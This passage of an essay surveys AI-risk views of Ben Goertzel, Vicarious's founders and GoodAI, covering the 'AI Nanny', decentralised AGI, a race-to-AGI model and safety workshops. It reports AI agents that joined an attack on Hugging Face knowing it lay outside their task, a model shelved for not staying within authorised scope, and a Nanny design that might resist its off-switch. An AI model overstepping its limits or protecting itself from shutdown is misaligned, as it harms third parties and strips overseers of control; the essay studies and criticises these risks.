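Now the compromise wins. A setting that looks technical has determined whether the majority can override a minority, which is an old political question. Goertzel expected arguments about such questions and considered the choice of settings a feature of his method. He suspected that Yudkowsky's method would need similar choices once anyone described it precisely.

A more serious weakness is that the method preserves common faults. Goertzel and Pitt imagined a man who wants to kill all Martians but aspires to non-violence. Yudkowsky's method would remove the desire to kill because the man would reject it on reflection. Goertzel's would remove it mainly because few people share it, so if most people hated Martians, the hatred might well survive. Goertzel conceded that his method would probably inherit more of humanity's bad side. The evidence criterion would help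 remove false beliefs about Martians but would do much less to remove cruelty.

By 2012 Goertzel preferred the name Coherent Blended Volition, because readers had taken "aggregated" to mean a simple average. He and Pitt now wanted people to do most of the blending themselves. Their model was a method that had helped opponents in South Africa at the end of apartheid. People with conflicting views explore possible futures together in detail, and everyone has to agree that the result keeps enough of what matters to them. A few dozen negotiators can sometimes manage this, but Goertzel and Pitt wanted to do it for the whole world over the internet, before the first powerful AGIs arrived. They recognised that social media mostly encouraged short exchanges among like-minded people.

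Even a perfect blend would only specify a machine's goals. In 2010 Goertzel thought OpenCog would very likely be rational in pursuing whatever goals it had. He thought the main open question was whether those goals would stay stable as the machine changed itself.

### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposed a machine that would stop people from building a more powerful one. It would be somewhat more intelligent than humans, perhaps as far above them as they are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would prevent dangerous technologies, help abolish disease and scarcity, and hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. By then, he hoped, people would know how to create superintelligence safely. The later journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*,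 also considers a Nanny that would hold back superintelligence forever.

He called the idea odious, and thought the same of government. But he expected technology to let small groups do more and more damage, and he did not think humans could keep watch over it all. He compared the Nanny to a supervisor in a room full of chimpanzees.

The argument depends on a Nanny being much easier to build safely than a self-improving superintelligence. Goertzel thought this was common sense, since the Nanny would not have to keep its goals through radical changes to itself. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disagreed and thought a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI, according to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*. Their view seems stronger. Limiting self-improvement removes one hard problem, but the Nanny would still need goals that expressed what people meant, and it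 would control the world from the start. It would be only as far above humans as humans are above apes, but that gap is enough to leave apes with very little say in their own future.

Goertzel included safeguards. The Nanny would avoid any action that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance, and would listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its goals. He admitted that it might misunderstand that last instruction too. It would also be instructed to prevent technologies that threatened its ability to carry out its goals, which could include an off-switch. Omohundro had warned that machines might acquire a drive to protect themselves, and the Nanny's designers would be programming in something close to that drive.

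Goertzel replied only "Oops" to the possibility that someone would discover a fatal flaw after the Nanny had taken control, when nobody could undo the mistake.

Goertzel's views on goal stability also changed to suit the argument. He saw no reason why a Nanny designed to pursue certain goals would be inclined to change them. Yet in his exchange with Muehlhauser, which began four months later, he suspected that the goals of real minds drift. In a guardian meant to rule for up to two centuries, goal drift would be very dangerous, and so would a mistaken goal that never changed.

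He also had no good account of how the Nanny would come to power. Either one group would install it without asking everybody else, or the most powerful governments would cooperate far more closely than they do now. Governments that cooperated that well might be able to agree on a pause instead.

### Many owners instead of one

For most of his career, Goertzel has argued for decentralised control of AI, whereas the Nanny would concentrate power more completely than any government has. He told the podcaster Liron Shapira that once the web became established, he was convinced AI should run on machines all over the world, with no central owner or controller (Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*).

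Goertzel and Pitt distrusted elite groups that claim to know what is best for everyone, even groups of saints. A secret laboratory can lose control of its work if its leaders change, a government seizes it or a member defects. Open projects also benefit from outside scrutiny, as in the programmers' saying "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow."

SingularityNET's marketplace for AI services puts this into practice. In 2024 it joined other blockchain-based AI projects in the ASI Alliance. Goertzel argues that AGI is much less likely to have the narrow goals of one company or army if thousands or millions of people contribute to it and govern it. He calls this approach "technically safer" as well as more ethical.

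Goertzel has a financial interest in that claim. Chace's *Never work with children or animals … or humans* introduced him as the founder and chief executive of SingularityNET, and the ASI Alliance has its own cryptocurrency token, which should gain value if more people use its platforms. He held the same view long before either organisation existed, so he is unlikely to have adopted it for money, but his financial interest does give him a reason not to abandon it.

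Decentralisation is a sensible response to the danger that whoever owns the first AGI will use it to dominate everyone else, but it offers less protection against misuse by outsiders. Goertzel and Pitt admitted that terrorists might copy an open project and turn it into something terrible. They took some comfort in how little use terrorist groups had made of dangerous knowledge that was already public, apparently because their members rarely had the skills to apply it. But a capable AI could supply those skills, and Goertzel had made a similar point in the Nanny essay, where he expected mass destruction to require less and less money, education and intelligence.

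Accidents are a different matter, because spreading ownership does nothing by itself to give a machine better goals. It may also increase the number of chances for something to go wrong. Suppose that 100 groups each run an AGI, and that each has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing an irreversible disaster:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The chance of at least one disaster is 63 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a single, equally careful laboratory. To reduce the total to 1 per cent, the other groups and their machines would have to stop about 99 out of every 100 disasters. A single laboratory may be more careless, or more likely to abuse its position, so these figures do not show that centralisation is safer overall.

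Goertzel and Pitt hoped that if one AGI in a community began to misbehave, others with similar ethics could correct it, especially if they could inspect its thoughts. They pointed to Bitcoin and the file-sharing system BitTorrent, which keep working as long as most of the computers in the network behave as intended. But they conceded that a community gives no protection if one member undergoes a hard takeoff and the rest are too weak to respond. It also gives little protection against a fault that all the members share, such as a bad goal learned by every machine running the same software.

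Open release also makes AI systems harder to stop. Once people have copied a program to thousands of computers, its makers cannot recall it, and nobody can switch off a network that has no central controller. Goertzel could reply that closed laboratories leak and that thieves may copy their models too. Even so, a laboratory has some chance of withdrawing a model it has kept private. The difficulty of recalling open systems matters for his own 2010 plan, in which humanity would study early systems and might then decide to pause.

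### From Bostrom to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Goertzel (2015) replied to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*. He read Bostrom as favouring heavy regulation of advanced AI, and perhaps its restriction to a small group of government-approved researchers. He compared Bostrom's ideas with those of David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, who describe intelligence as an open-ended process of development rather than the pursuit of a fixed goal.

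Goertzel still relies on the idea of an open-ended mind. He thinks a mind able to improve itself radically would tend towards nuance and good relations with others, and would be unlikely to devote itself to one foolish aim. If so, the paperclip machine is a poor guide to real AGI. But an open-ended mind could still develop in ways that are bad for people. People also often give machines fixed goals to get particular work done.

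The best-known call for a pause came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. This was far more modest than the ban Goertzel and Pitt had considered in 2012, and it avoided the difficulty they saw in deciding where narrow AI ends. Their point about competitors still applied, since a laboratory that ignored the letter would gain an advantage over those that paused. Goertzel had also become more opposed to waiting for proof of safety, and in May 2024 he published a post titled *Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept*.

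Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Goertzel replied that October in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* and described his conclusion as largely unchanged since 2010: nobody can rule out extinction, but that does not make it nearly certain. A reader commented that he had overstated the book's claim, which concerns superintelligence built with anything like current techniques. Hyperon, Goertzel's current design, differs greatly from today's language models, but that does not clearly exempt it. Yudkowsky and Soares also make their claim depend on anything like the present understanding of AI, which a different architecture does not by itself improve.

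As his main new evidence for a link between intelligence and values, Goertzel wrote that mammals are generally more intelligent and compassionate than reptiles, and that humans extend their compassion more widely than most other mammals. But mammals depend on parental care, so their compassion may have evolved for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Humans also farm and kill animals on an enormous scale. Goertzel and Pitt had reported this objection in 2012 from the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who thought a vastly superior machine would be as unlikely to worry about humans as humans are to worry about lesser creatures.

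Goertzel also cited language models, whose behaviour developers can influence through training. These models are fair evidence, unavailable in 2010, that machines can learn something of human values. They are much weaker evidence that intelligence and values go together, because training can push a capable model towards bad behaviour as well as good. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 also showed how incomplete developers' influence can be.

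Goertzel is less confident about this link than his reply to the book suggests. In the debate with Shapira, he said a superintelligence might well converge on compassionate values even if it started off nasty. But he said he had tried to convince himself of this and hadn't "quite managed to yet". He also volunteered that an AI less intelligent than humans could kill everybody. In his example, somebody connects a coding assistant to American military systems, and a software fault gives it control of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

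In his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Goertzel still gives no numerical probability of catastrophe. He is more worried that AI will destroy jobs faster than new ones appear, and that poor countries unable to support the unemployed will suffer terrorism and fascist crackdowns. He also thinks that frightening people about AGI could drive its development underground or hand control to a small elite.

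In 2010, Goertzel saw a pause as one choice humanity might make after studying early systems, but by 2025 he considered a halt next to impossible. He also now expects AGI very soon, around 2029 or slightly earlier, through some combination of technologies that goes beyond scaled-up language models. In a part of the debate that Shapira titled "FOOM in a Matter of Months", Goertzel told him that progress should accelerate further once a human-level machine can revise its own code and build new hardware. In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt had hoped that progress would be slow enough for researchers to reconsider their designs and their ideas about ethics at every stage, but Goertzel's current timeline leaves about three years for this.

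## Dileep George and Scott Phoenix of Vicarious: slow progress and common sense

Unlike Goertzel, who now expects AGI very soon, Dileep George and D. Scott Phoenix of Vicarious were reassured by their belief that AGI would take a long time and that everyone would see it coming. George also had an argument that did not depend on timing, which was that a machine clever enough to cause a catastrophe would also understand why people would object to one.

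George had co-founded Numenta with Hawkins while a doctoral student at Stanford, and he brought the idea of learning from the neocortex to Vicarious. In a 2015 World Economic Forum interview, *How artificial intelligence is getting even smarter*, Phoenix said the company was building a mathematical model of the brain so that machines could learn to solve problems as people do. He was more specific in *Vicarious Is The AI Company That Includes Zuckerberg, Bezos, Musk, And Thiel* (High, 2016), where he said that the program, given the sensory experiences a human has from birth to adulthood, should learn the same concepts and have the same abilities.

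Elon Musk, one of Vicarious's investors, told CNBC in June 2014 that he had put money into the company and DeepMind to "keep an eye on what's going on", not to make a return (Weiss, 2014, *Elon Musk*). His money also helped fund the research he wanted to watch. He mentioned the *Terminator* films and said people should try to make sure that AI's outcomes were good (Fortune, 2017). These remarks are good evidence that Musk was worried, but little evidence of what the founders thought.

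### The robot that dries the oceans

George set out his case in January 2016 in a World Economic Forum article, *No, the robots are not about to rise up and destroy us*. He begins with a robot that is asked to dry up some spilled water and keeps going until it has dried up the world's oceans. The example closely resembles Bostrom's paperclip machine, but George presents it as a Hollywood fantasy and does not discuss Bostrom or Omohundro.

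He expects AGI to arrive slowly, because it will take teams of scientists many years and several fundamental discoveries. He thinks each milestone will interest the public and be worth money, so developers will probably share and celebrate it. He asks readers to imagine the response to a robot that could treat Ebola patients or clean up nuclear waste at Fukushima.

George argues that a robot is "very, very unlikely" to be smart enough to work out how to dry the oceans without also understanding why that would be a problem. He adds that researchers must get computers to operate according to common sense and expectation before reaching even the first level of AGI. He thinks people who predict doom are imagining an AGI that still lacks this common sense.

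If George is right about common sense, nobody could build AGI without solving the safety problem, so a careless company would gain nothing by skipping safety work. Companies also have a commercial reason to fix obvious faults, since few people would buy a robot that wrecked the house. Language models, too, have become good at working out what people mean, and will suggest a towel when asked how to deal with spilled water.

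### Understanding an objection and caring about it

George's argument requires a machine to use common sense to predict what people want and then to act on that prediction, but only the ability to predict follows from its being intelligent.

Suppose a robot has to drain a flooded basement. It can pump the water into the street drain, which takes six hours, or into a neighbour's garden, which takes two. It starts each plan at 10 points, then subtracts one point for every hour and *w* times the damage to other people, where *w* is a weight. It correctly estimates the damage to the garden at 10 points.

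street drain: 10 − 6 = 4

garden: 10 − 2 − 10*w* = 8 − 10*w*

The robot uses the drain only if *w* is above 0.4. A more intelligent robot might estimate the damage better, but knowing more about gardens or neighbours would not change *w*, which is how much the damage counts in its decisions. If *w* is zero, extra understanding could make matters worse, because the robot might foresee that the neighbour would object and wait until she was asleep.

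George could correctly reply that a robot aiming to do what its owner meant would use the drain, because the owner never wanted the garden flooded. Such a robot would need plenty of common sense, but it would also need the goal of doing what people mean. Phoenix's target for Vicarious does not include that goal, and Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to give it to a brain-like machine.

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face are an example of the gap. By METR's account, they recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. George could answer that these agents were not AGI and that their behaviour shows how much common sense they still lacked. But they were capable enough to break into a company, so even if every true AGI has common sense, that would not protect against powerful systems that come before it.

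Hawkins reached a similar conclusion about the danger for a different reason. He relies on the machine having no motives of its own, so his map would be harmless even if it contained nothing about people. George gives his robot a task and relies on its understanding to keep it from going too far. So Hawkins can accept the orthogonality thesis, but George has to deny it, at least in practice, if he expects understanding alone to produce good behaviour. This puts George closer to Goertzel, who thinks intelligence and goals are linked, though George doesn't argue for such a link in his article.

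### Asteroids, viruses and proportion

Phoenix made a milder case in the 2015 interview, saying it was good that scientists studied the possible dangers of AI, just as others study asteroids that might hit the Earth and viruses that might cause deadly epidemics. He objected to singling out AI research for "the frequency and fervour of concern" it was attracting. He said there were many safety problems to solve at the time, and AI was a small part of them.

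Russell had used an asteroid to argue for starting work on a defence early. Phoenix did not oppose such work, so they disagreed about how much of it the world needed. His comparison leaves out the important difference that AI companies could create the danger themselves, while astronomers only look for dangerous asteroids. Virologists do sometimes make viruses more dangerous to study them, and laboratories that handle the worst ones must follow strict containment rules. If AI research resembles virology, companies like Vicarious should have had similar duties.

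The interviewer also asked Phoenix whether AI might learn to improve itself and quickly surpass human understanding. Phoenix replied that no great thing is ever created suddenly and that advances in AI would not catch the industry by surprise. The atomic bomb is an awkward case for this maxim, because it surprised most people other than the physicists who worked on it. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and less than seven years later the United States destroyed Hiroshima with a bomb it had developed in secret.

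Phoenix himself gave a reason to expect fast progress. A human brain has about a thousand times as many neurons as a frog's, and he said that evolution took about 250 million years to produce that increase, whereas computers improve a thousandfold every ten years or so. He was explaining why AGI was feasible, and AGI requires more than computing power, but the comparison makes slow progress look less certain.

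Phoenix was bolder still about what would happen once AGI existed. In Freethink's *Meet the startup developing human-level artificial intelligence*, he said it could help solve problems such as curing cancer and inventing fusion power "in hours or days". A machine that could do this could presumably also start Good's intelligence explosion, so extremely fast change would follow the slow progress up to AGI. If running clinical trials and building power stations would slow that change, then "hours or days" was a great exaggeration.

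### What the founders signed and what Vicarious did

Both founders signed an open letter in January 2015, and the *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, names them among the first signatories. The letter's text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), calls for more research on making AI systems do what people want, and describes this work as important, timely and possible to start at once. It does not mention extinction. Yudkowsky and Goertzel also signed it, though they disagreed about nearly every step of the risk argument, so a signature is weak evidence of how dangerous someone thought AGI would be.

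George cited the letter in his article as evidence that Vicarious took risks seriously. He said its subject ranged from legal frameworks for self-driving cars to algorithms for verifying software, topics only loosely related to the risk of a machine resisting human control.

Around the time of the letter, a journalist asked Vicarious how much time and money it spent on guarding against superintelligence. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) paraphrases Phoenix as saying that the company was doing nothing about it and that the subject was not on its radar. The journalist thought fear of superintelligence was silly and meant this as praise, so he had no obvious motive to make Vicarious look negligent. However, he had collected the answers for another article, and Phoenix may have replied before he signed the letter. Musk had written that the leading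 AI companies recognised the danger and had taken great steps to ensure safety, but Phoenix's reply suggests that this was not true of Vicarious.

George also signed the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 guidelines from a 2017 conference in California. One of them, reproduced in a California legislature resolution on LegiScan, is that investment in AI should come with funding for research on its beneficial use. Vicarious raised a lot of money, but it does not appear to have published any research on AI safety. Its best-known papers are about vision and planning. Better perception might make a robot less likely to hit someone, but it does not help anyone choose the robot's goals.

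Another principle on the Future of Life Institute's list is that developers must apply strict safety and control measures to AI that could rapidly improve or copy itself. George could sign this and still think such systems were far away. But he has also said he doesn't think anyone can regulate AI development, because he found it hard to imagine rules that wouldn't kill innovation. In the Berlin Policy Journal interview *Some Jobs Might Be Done Entirely by AI*, he said governments should instead regulate the wealth that AI creates. That would leave the safety and control measures to the developers themselves.

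Vicarious did make one unusual commitment, to put social good above investors' returns. Phoenix discussed this decision in an interview for Metis Strategy, *Scott Phoenix, Co-Founder of Vicarious* (2016), and argued that more companies should do the same. The company's patents give its name as Vicarious FPC, Inc., and the initials match the flexible purpose corporation, a California legal form that lets directors sacrifice some profit for a stated social purpose but does not require them to put that purpose first.

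This could have mattered if investors had pressed the company to release something dangerous. But a company that puts social good first will act on its own idea of what is good. Phoenix thought AGI would help cure cancer, so he could have believed that building it quickly would do the most good. Alphabet bought Vicarious before it came close to AGI, so nobody found out how the founders would have used their freedom.

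### Slow progress, ten years later

George predicted that progress would be both gradual, with no very large jumps, and slow, taking a long time. But progress can be gradual and still be fast.

METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs for it. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. The length had doubled every 196 days on average since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

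To go from a one-hour task to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 11 doublings:

11 × 196 days ≈ 5.9 years

11 × 89 days ≈ 2.7 years

Both paths are perfectly smooth, and neither would leave governments much time to prepare.

These dates are not reliable forecasts. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent estimates by up to 20 per cent, and it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Most of those tasks involve software and have a clear test of success, unlike much of what people do at work. Somebody also has to check the work of a model that fails half the time. Still, an error of 20 per cent is small compared with a sixtyfold increase in 29 months.

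The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one index. GPT-4 scored about 126, GPT-5 scored 150 and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 167. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. Scores rose at about the same rate from GPT-5 to Astra. This looks like one acceleration followed by steady growth, which fits gradual progress better than a sudden takeoff. But a point on the index has no fixed meaning outside the tests, so the score could rise steadily while the models' abilities grow unevenly.

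The record so far therefore suggests that George was right to expect gradual progress but wrong to expect slow progress, at least for the abilities these tests measure. But he doubts that scaling up transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, will lead to AGI. He has compared language models to airships, which were large and successful while the Wright brothers' machine could still barely fly. On this view, the rapid progress has been in the wrong technology, and AGI may still be a long way off.

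But the comparison undermines his other reason for confidence. If a neglected method overtakes language models, most people will have ignored its early progress because the older technology worked better. Companies could then run it in data centres they had already built for language models. Its inventors might have worked on it for twenty years, but everyone else would have much less time to react.

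### What developers share

George expected developers to share their progress because it would be commercially valuable. But commercial value is also a reason for secrecy, and Vicarious was slow to publish its own work. It announced in 2013 that its software could solve captchas, the distorted text that websites use to tell people from machines, but did not publish a full account of the method in a scientific journal until 2017. Phoenix saw freedom from academic pressure to publish as one advantage of a start-up.

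Developers in 2026 celebrate their results much as George predicted, but keep a lot of the substance to themselves. In October, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). The company had already limited GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra that month because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

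George was counting on outsiders to see each step towards AGI. Holding back a dangerous model is sensible, and the public did learn that these models existed. But outsiders now depend on a company to tell them what its most capable systems can do, and they may hear about a problem only after the company's staff have found it.

### After the sale to Alphabet

Phoenix became a partner at the investment firm 50Y, according to VCDir's *Scott Phoenix*, and his fullest public comments on AI risk date from his years at Vicarious. In May 2024, George, who was working at DeepMind, said more in an interview for The Trajectory's *Dileep George* (2024), subtitled "Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor". He argued that AI would develop gradually enough for people to notice problems and adapt to them.

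He had reasoned the same way in the Berlin interview, saying that computers had brought viruses but had also given people the means to fight them. Antivirus software works because the damage is usually limited, so someone can study the virus on an infected machine, write a defence and send it to the others. This would fail against the irreversible disaster that the risk argument describes. Whether AI remains a tool also depends partly on what users choose. A company that lets an AI run its business without human approval may beat one that keeps a person in charge of every decision.

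More recently, George used Bluesky to promote his essay on "the risks of *not* building AGI". This defence differs from the one he made in 2016, because someone who thinks AGI is harmless has no need to weigh its dangers against the harm of going without it. A person can still consistently believe both that the danger is small and that delay would do great harm.

In February 2026 George left DeepMind to lead AGI research at the Astera Institute, a nonprofit that has committed more than $1 billion to the work over ten years. Astera co-founder Jed McCaleb (2026) announced the appointment in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, where he wrote that nobody yet knows how to build systems whose goals stay aligned with human values in circumstances they were not trained for. He hopes that designs based on the brain will be "more naturally aligned" with how people think.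 These are McCaleb's words, not George's, but George now leads a project that treats alignment as unsolved, at least for current systems. *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026), a Forbes article republished by QOSHE, reports that George himself hopes for AI that is more transparent and controllable than today's.

A brain-like machine might well be easier to understand than a transformer, since neuroscientists could compare its workings with those of animal brains, but its goals might not be any better. McCaleb told Forbes that transformers lack motivation, among other things, and his announcement includes plans for agents that learn from rewards and pursue goals over long periods. Somebody at Astera will have to decide what to reward, which is the problem Byrnes raised about Hawkins's machine.

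Astera also plans to publish its research openly, as George had expected developers to do. It can do so because a philanthropist funds its work. George told Forbes that start-ups have to worry about their next funding round and the demonstration that will secure it.

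## Marek Rosa and GoodAI: safety research on the race to AGI

The founders of Vicarious signed open letters about AI risk. Marek Rosa, whose company GoodAI was competing in the AI race, went further and paid people to look for ways to make the race less dangerous.

Rosa is a game developer in Prague. He put $10 million into GoodAI, paid for by the success of *Space Engineers*, a game from his studio, Keen Software House. In *The 5 Million Dollar General AI Challenge is a Path to Human-level AI* (2017), an essay for the Singularity Weblog, he wrote that GoodAI's mission was to develop AGI "as fast as possible" to help humanity and understand the universe. He expected AGI to improve every other tool, so he saw little point in working on medicine or space travel first.

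A clock in GoodAI's office counted down to AGI. It read 3,482 days when the essay appeared in February 2017, which puts the deadline around the start of September 2026. Rosa said he didn't know whether AGI would take 3 years or 30, and that the clock was there to keep his team focused.

### What a curriculum might do for safety

*A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence* (Rosa and Feyereisl, 2016) describes intelligence as a way of searching for solutions, and a skill as anything that narrows the search. In its example, a newborn has almost no chance of learning directly how to get to the airport, but a child who can already walk and open doors has much less left to work out. GoodAI planned to teach an agent simple skills in a simulated toy world called the School for AI, and then have it build harder skills from them. Once the agent understood language, its teachers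 would mostly guide it with words instead of a built-in feedback signal. After reaching human level, the agent would continue to improve itself.

Rosa and Feyereisl thought this method might also make the agent safer. Its teachers could teach it general skills before anyone decided how to use them, so they would not have to give it a single overall objective at the start. When a user later set a goal, the agent would probably use skills it already had, just as the child would walk to the airport instead of trying to learn to fly, and so would be less likely to invent a harmful strategy. Rosa also wrote in his essay that the School could teach an AI "positive human biases", which he thought would help align its values with human values.

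This proposal is more specific than anything Hawkins or George offered, but an agent can still combine harmless skills into a harmful strategy. The company machine that Byrnes imagined could break into the stock exchange with ordinary programming skills. An agent with 10 skills can combine them into 1,000 three-step sequences, which a patient teacher could check, but an agent with 1,000 skills has a billion, which is too many. The protection therefore weakens as the agent becomes more capable.

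Rosa and Feyereisl also list this tendency as a drawback of their approach, since a child who always walks may never discover that flying is better. Any company that wanted better results would try to weaken the tendency, and would lose some of the safety benefit.

They admitted that nothing guaranteed the agent would keep working as expected once its teachers removed the feedback signal. In his essay, Rosa listed other unsolved problems, including how to stop an AI's self-improvement once it has started. The framework is a plan, and GoodAI does not appear to have published an experiment testing whether agents taught this way avoid harm. Agents that could reuse skills well enough for such a test may not have existed. In 2017 GoodAI held a contest for agents that use old skills to learn new ones, but the jury chose no winner and split $7,000 among four finalists, according to GoodAI's *Round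 results*.

### The AI Roadmap Institute

The 2016 framework included plans for an AI safety team and an AI Roadmap Institute. The institute would compare different groups' plans for reaching AGI, and plans for keeping humanity safe before and after AGI arrived. Its motto, on GoodAI's *AI Roadmap Institute* page, began "Accelerating the search for safe human-level artificial intelligence". Rosa called the institute independent, but GoodAI staff made up most of its team, including its executive director, Jan Feyereisl. It also had outside advisers, such as the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy.

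In 2017 the institute began holding workshops on the race to AGI. Its work drew on a mathematical model by three researchers connected with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is a random number between 0 and µ. It chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow it down, so its score is

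*c* − *s*

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. If *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. A large µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to the team, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it also loses ε/*n*, because its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

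*s* = µ/(*en*)

chance of disaster = 1 − µ/(*en*)

If µ is at least *en*, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Halving the enmity raises safety to 0.8 and reduces the risk to 20 per cent.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', weak teams take bigger risks than strong ones. As long as µ is below *en* − *e* + 1:

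chance of disaster = 1 − µ*n* / [(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)]

For larger values of µ:

chance of disaster = (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ / [(*n* + 1)µⁿ]

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second-placed team, Δ. The leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if Δ is larger than *e*, so a narrow lead means few precautions. When µ is at least *e*, averaging over all possible leads gives:

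chance of disaster = 1 − µ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] + (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹ / [*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ]

When µ is smaller than *e*, the last term disappears. The table shows the risk for a µ of 2 and an enmity of 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this example, more teams and more information both make a disaster more likely. But if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is then more likely to be a team strong enough to take precautions without losing the race.

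The finding about information also depends on assuming that even the smallest lead decides the race. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* relaxes this assumption, so that a small lead only improves a team's chance of winning. Teams that learn they are close may still cut corners on safety, but teams that learn they are far apart compete less. This second effect matters more as small leads become less decisive, and eventually public knowledge about capabilities makes everyone better off.

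Nobody can measure µ or *e* for real companies, so the percentages are only illustrations. The model also assumes that safety work always slows development, although some of it makes a product more useful. The main lesson, that teams that all want to avoid a disaster can still make one likely, doesn't depend on exact numbers.

### Two workshops on the race

The institute held its first workshop on the AGI race in Prague in May 2017. Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER in Cambridge, reported the results in *Avoiding the Precipice* (2017). They expected the first AGI to improve so quickly that nobody could catch up with its owner, and feared that developers racing to build it first would neglect slow and tedious safety work.

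They drew two example roadmaps. One shows how the problem might develop before AGI exists, with the actors and risk factors that matter at each stage. The other focuses on the dilemmas an imaginary company faces after it builds the first AGI. This second roadmap traces decisions by actors such as developers, governments and rogue groups to outcomes marked in traffic-light colours. In related scenarios, GoodAI treated AGI in one case as an existential risk and in another as a powerful tool that would disrupt society. It suggested that people might need a basic income or a share of the new AI economy.

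Afanasjeva and colleagues recommended that developers begin with cooperation that requires little of them, such as training staff together, and build trust from there. They also recommended that alliances admit new members gradually, that safety research be open, and that anyone be able to get advice anonymously through an "AI safety helpline". They thought developers who disagreed about when AGI would arrive could still work together on faults in current systems, such as bias.

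A helpline would be useful to a developer who wants to be safe but doesn't know how. Teams in the race model already know how but take fewer precautions because they want to win, so free advice would help them only if it made precautions less of a disadvantage in the race. Afanasjeva and colleagues also wrote that any sensible developer would want to keep its AI from harming humanity, but the five teams in the example want that too and still accept a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

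Their case for openness is stronger for safety methods than for research progress. A laboratory can share a safety method without telling rivals how close it is to AGI, but publishing its progress might reveal that the race is close. Afanasjeva and colleagues were aware of this problem and noted that some seemingly sensible forms of cooperation might make AI development less safe.

A second workshop took place in Tokyo in October 2017. In their report, Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership wrote that it was perhaps better to manage the race than to avoid it, because competition can focus people's efforts and bring out the best solutions. They wanted a future in which it was acceptable to come second, which in the race model would lower enmity and therefore risk. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) later used the same model to study an agreement by companies to share extraordinary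 profits from AI. GoodAI put more emphasis on getting existing developers to cooperate than Goertzel, who would have spread control of AGI among many owners.

The Tokyo report also includes the claim that people were, for the time being, a greater risk than AI itself. Rosa and colleagues worried that frightening media stories would lead to overregulation. This was a reasonable view of 2017's AI systems, but it was also convenient for GoodAI, which wanted to build AGI and employed Millership as its PR manager.

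### The "Solving the AI Race" prize

In January 2018, GoodAI invited the public to propose ways to reduce the dangers of an AI race. It offered $15,000 in prizes as part of its General AI Challenge, a series of contests with a total fund of $5 million. In *Launch of "Solving the AI Race" round of the General AI Challenge*, Rosa (2018) named an advisory board that included people from Facebook, Microsoft and Tencent. By the May deadline, 194 people from 41 countries had registered and GoodAI had received 59 entries, according to its *Solving the AI Race*.

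GoodAI's staff read all the entries and drew up an anonymous shortlist for five judges, including Rosa and Yampolskiy. The judges gave each entry up to three points on each of five criteria:

- impact, or how much it would improve the chances of a good future;
- feasibility;
- acceptance, or how likely the people involved were to agree to it;
- integrity, or how ethical it was;
- novelty.

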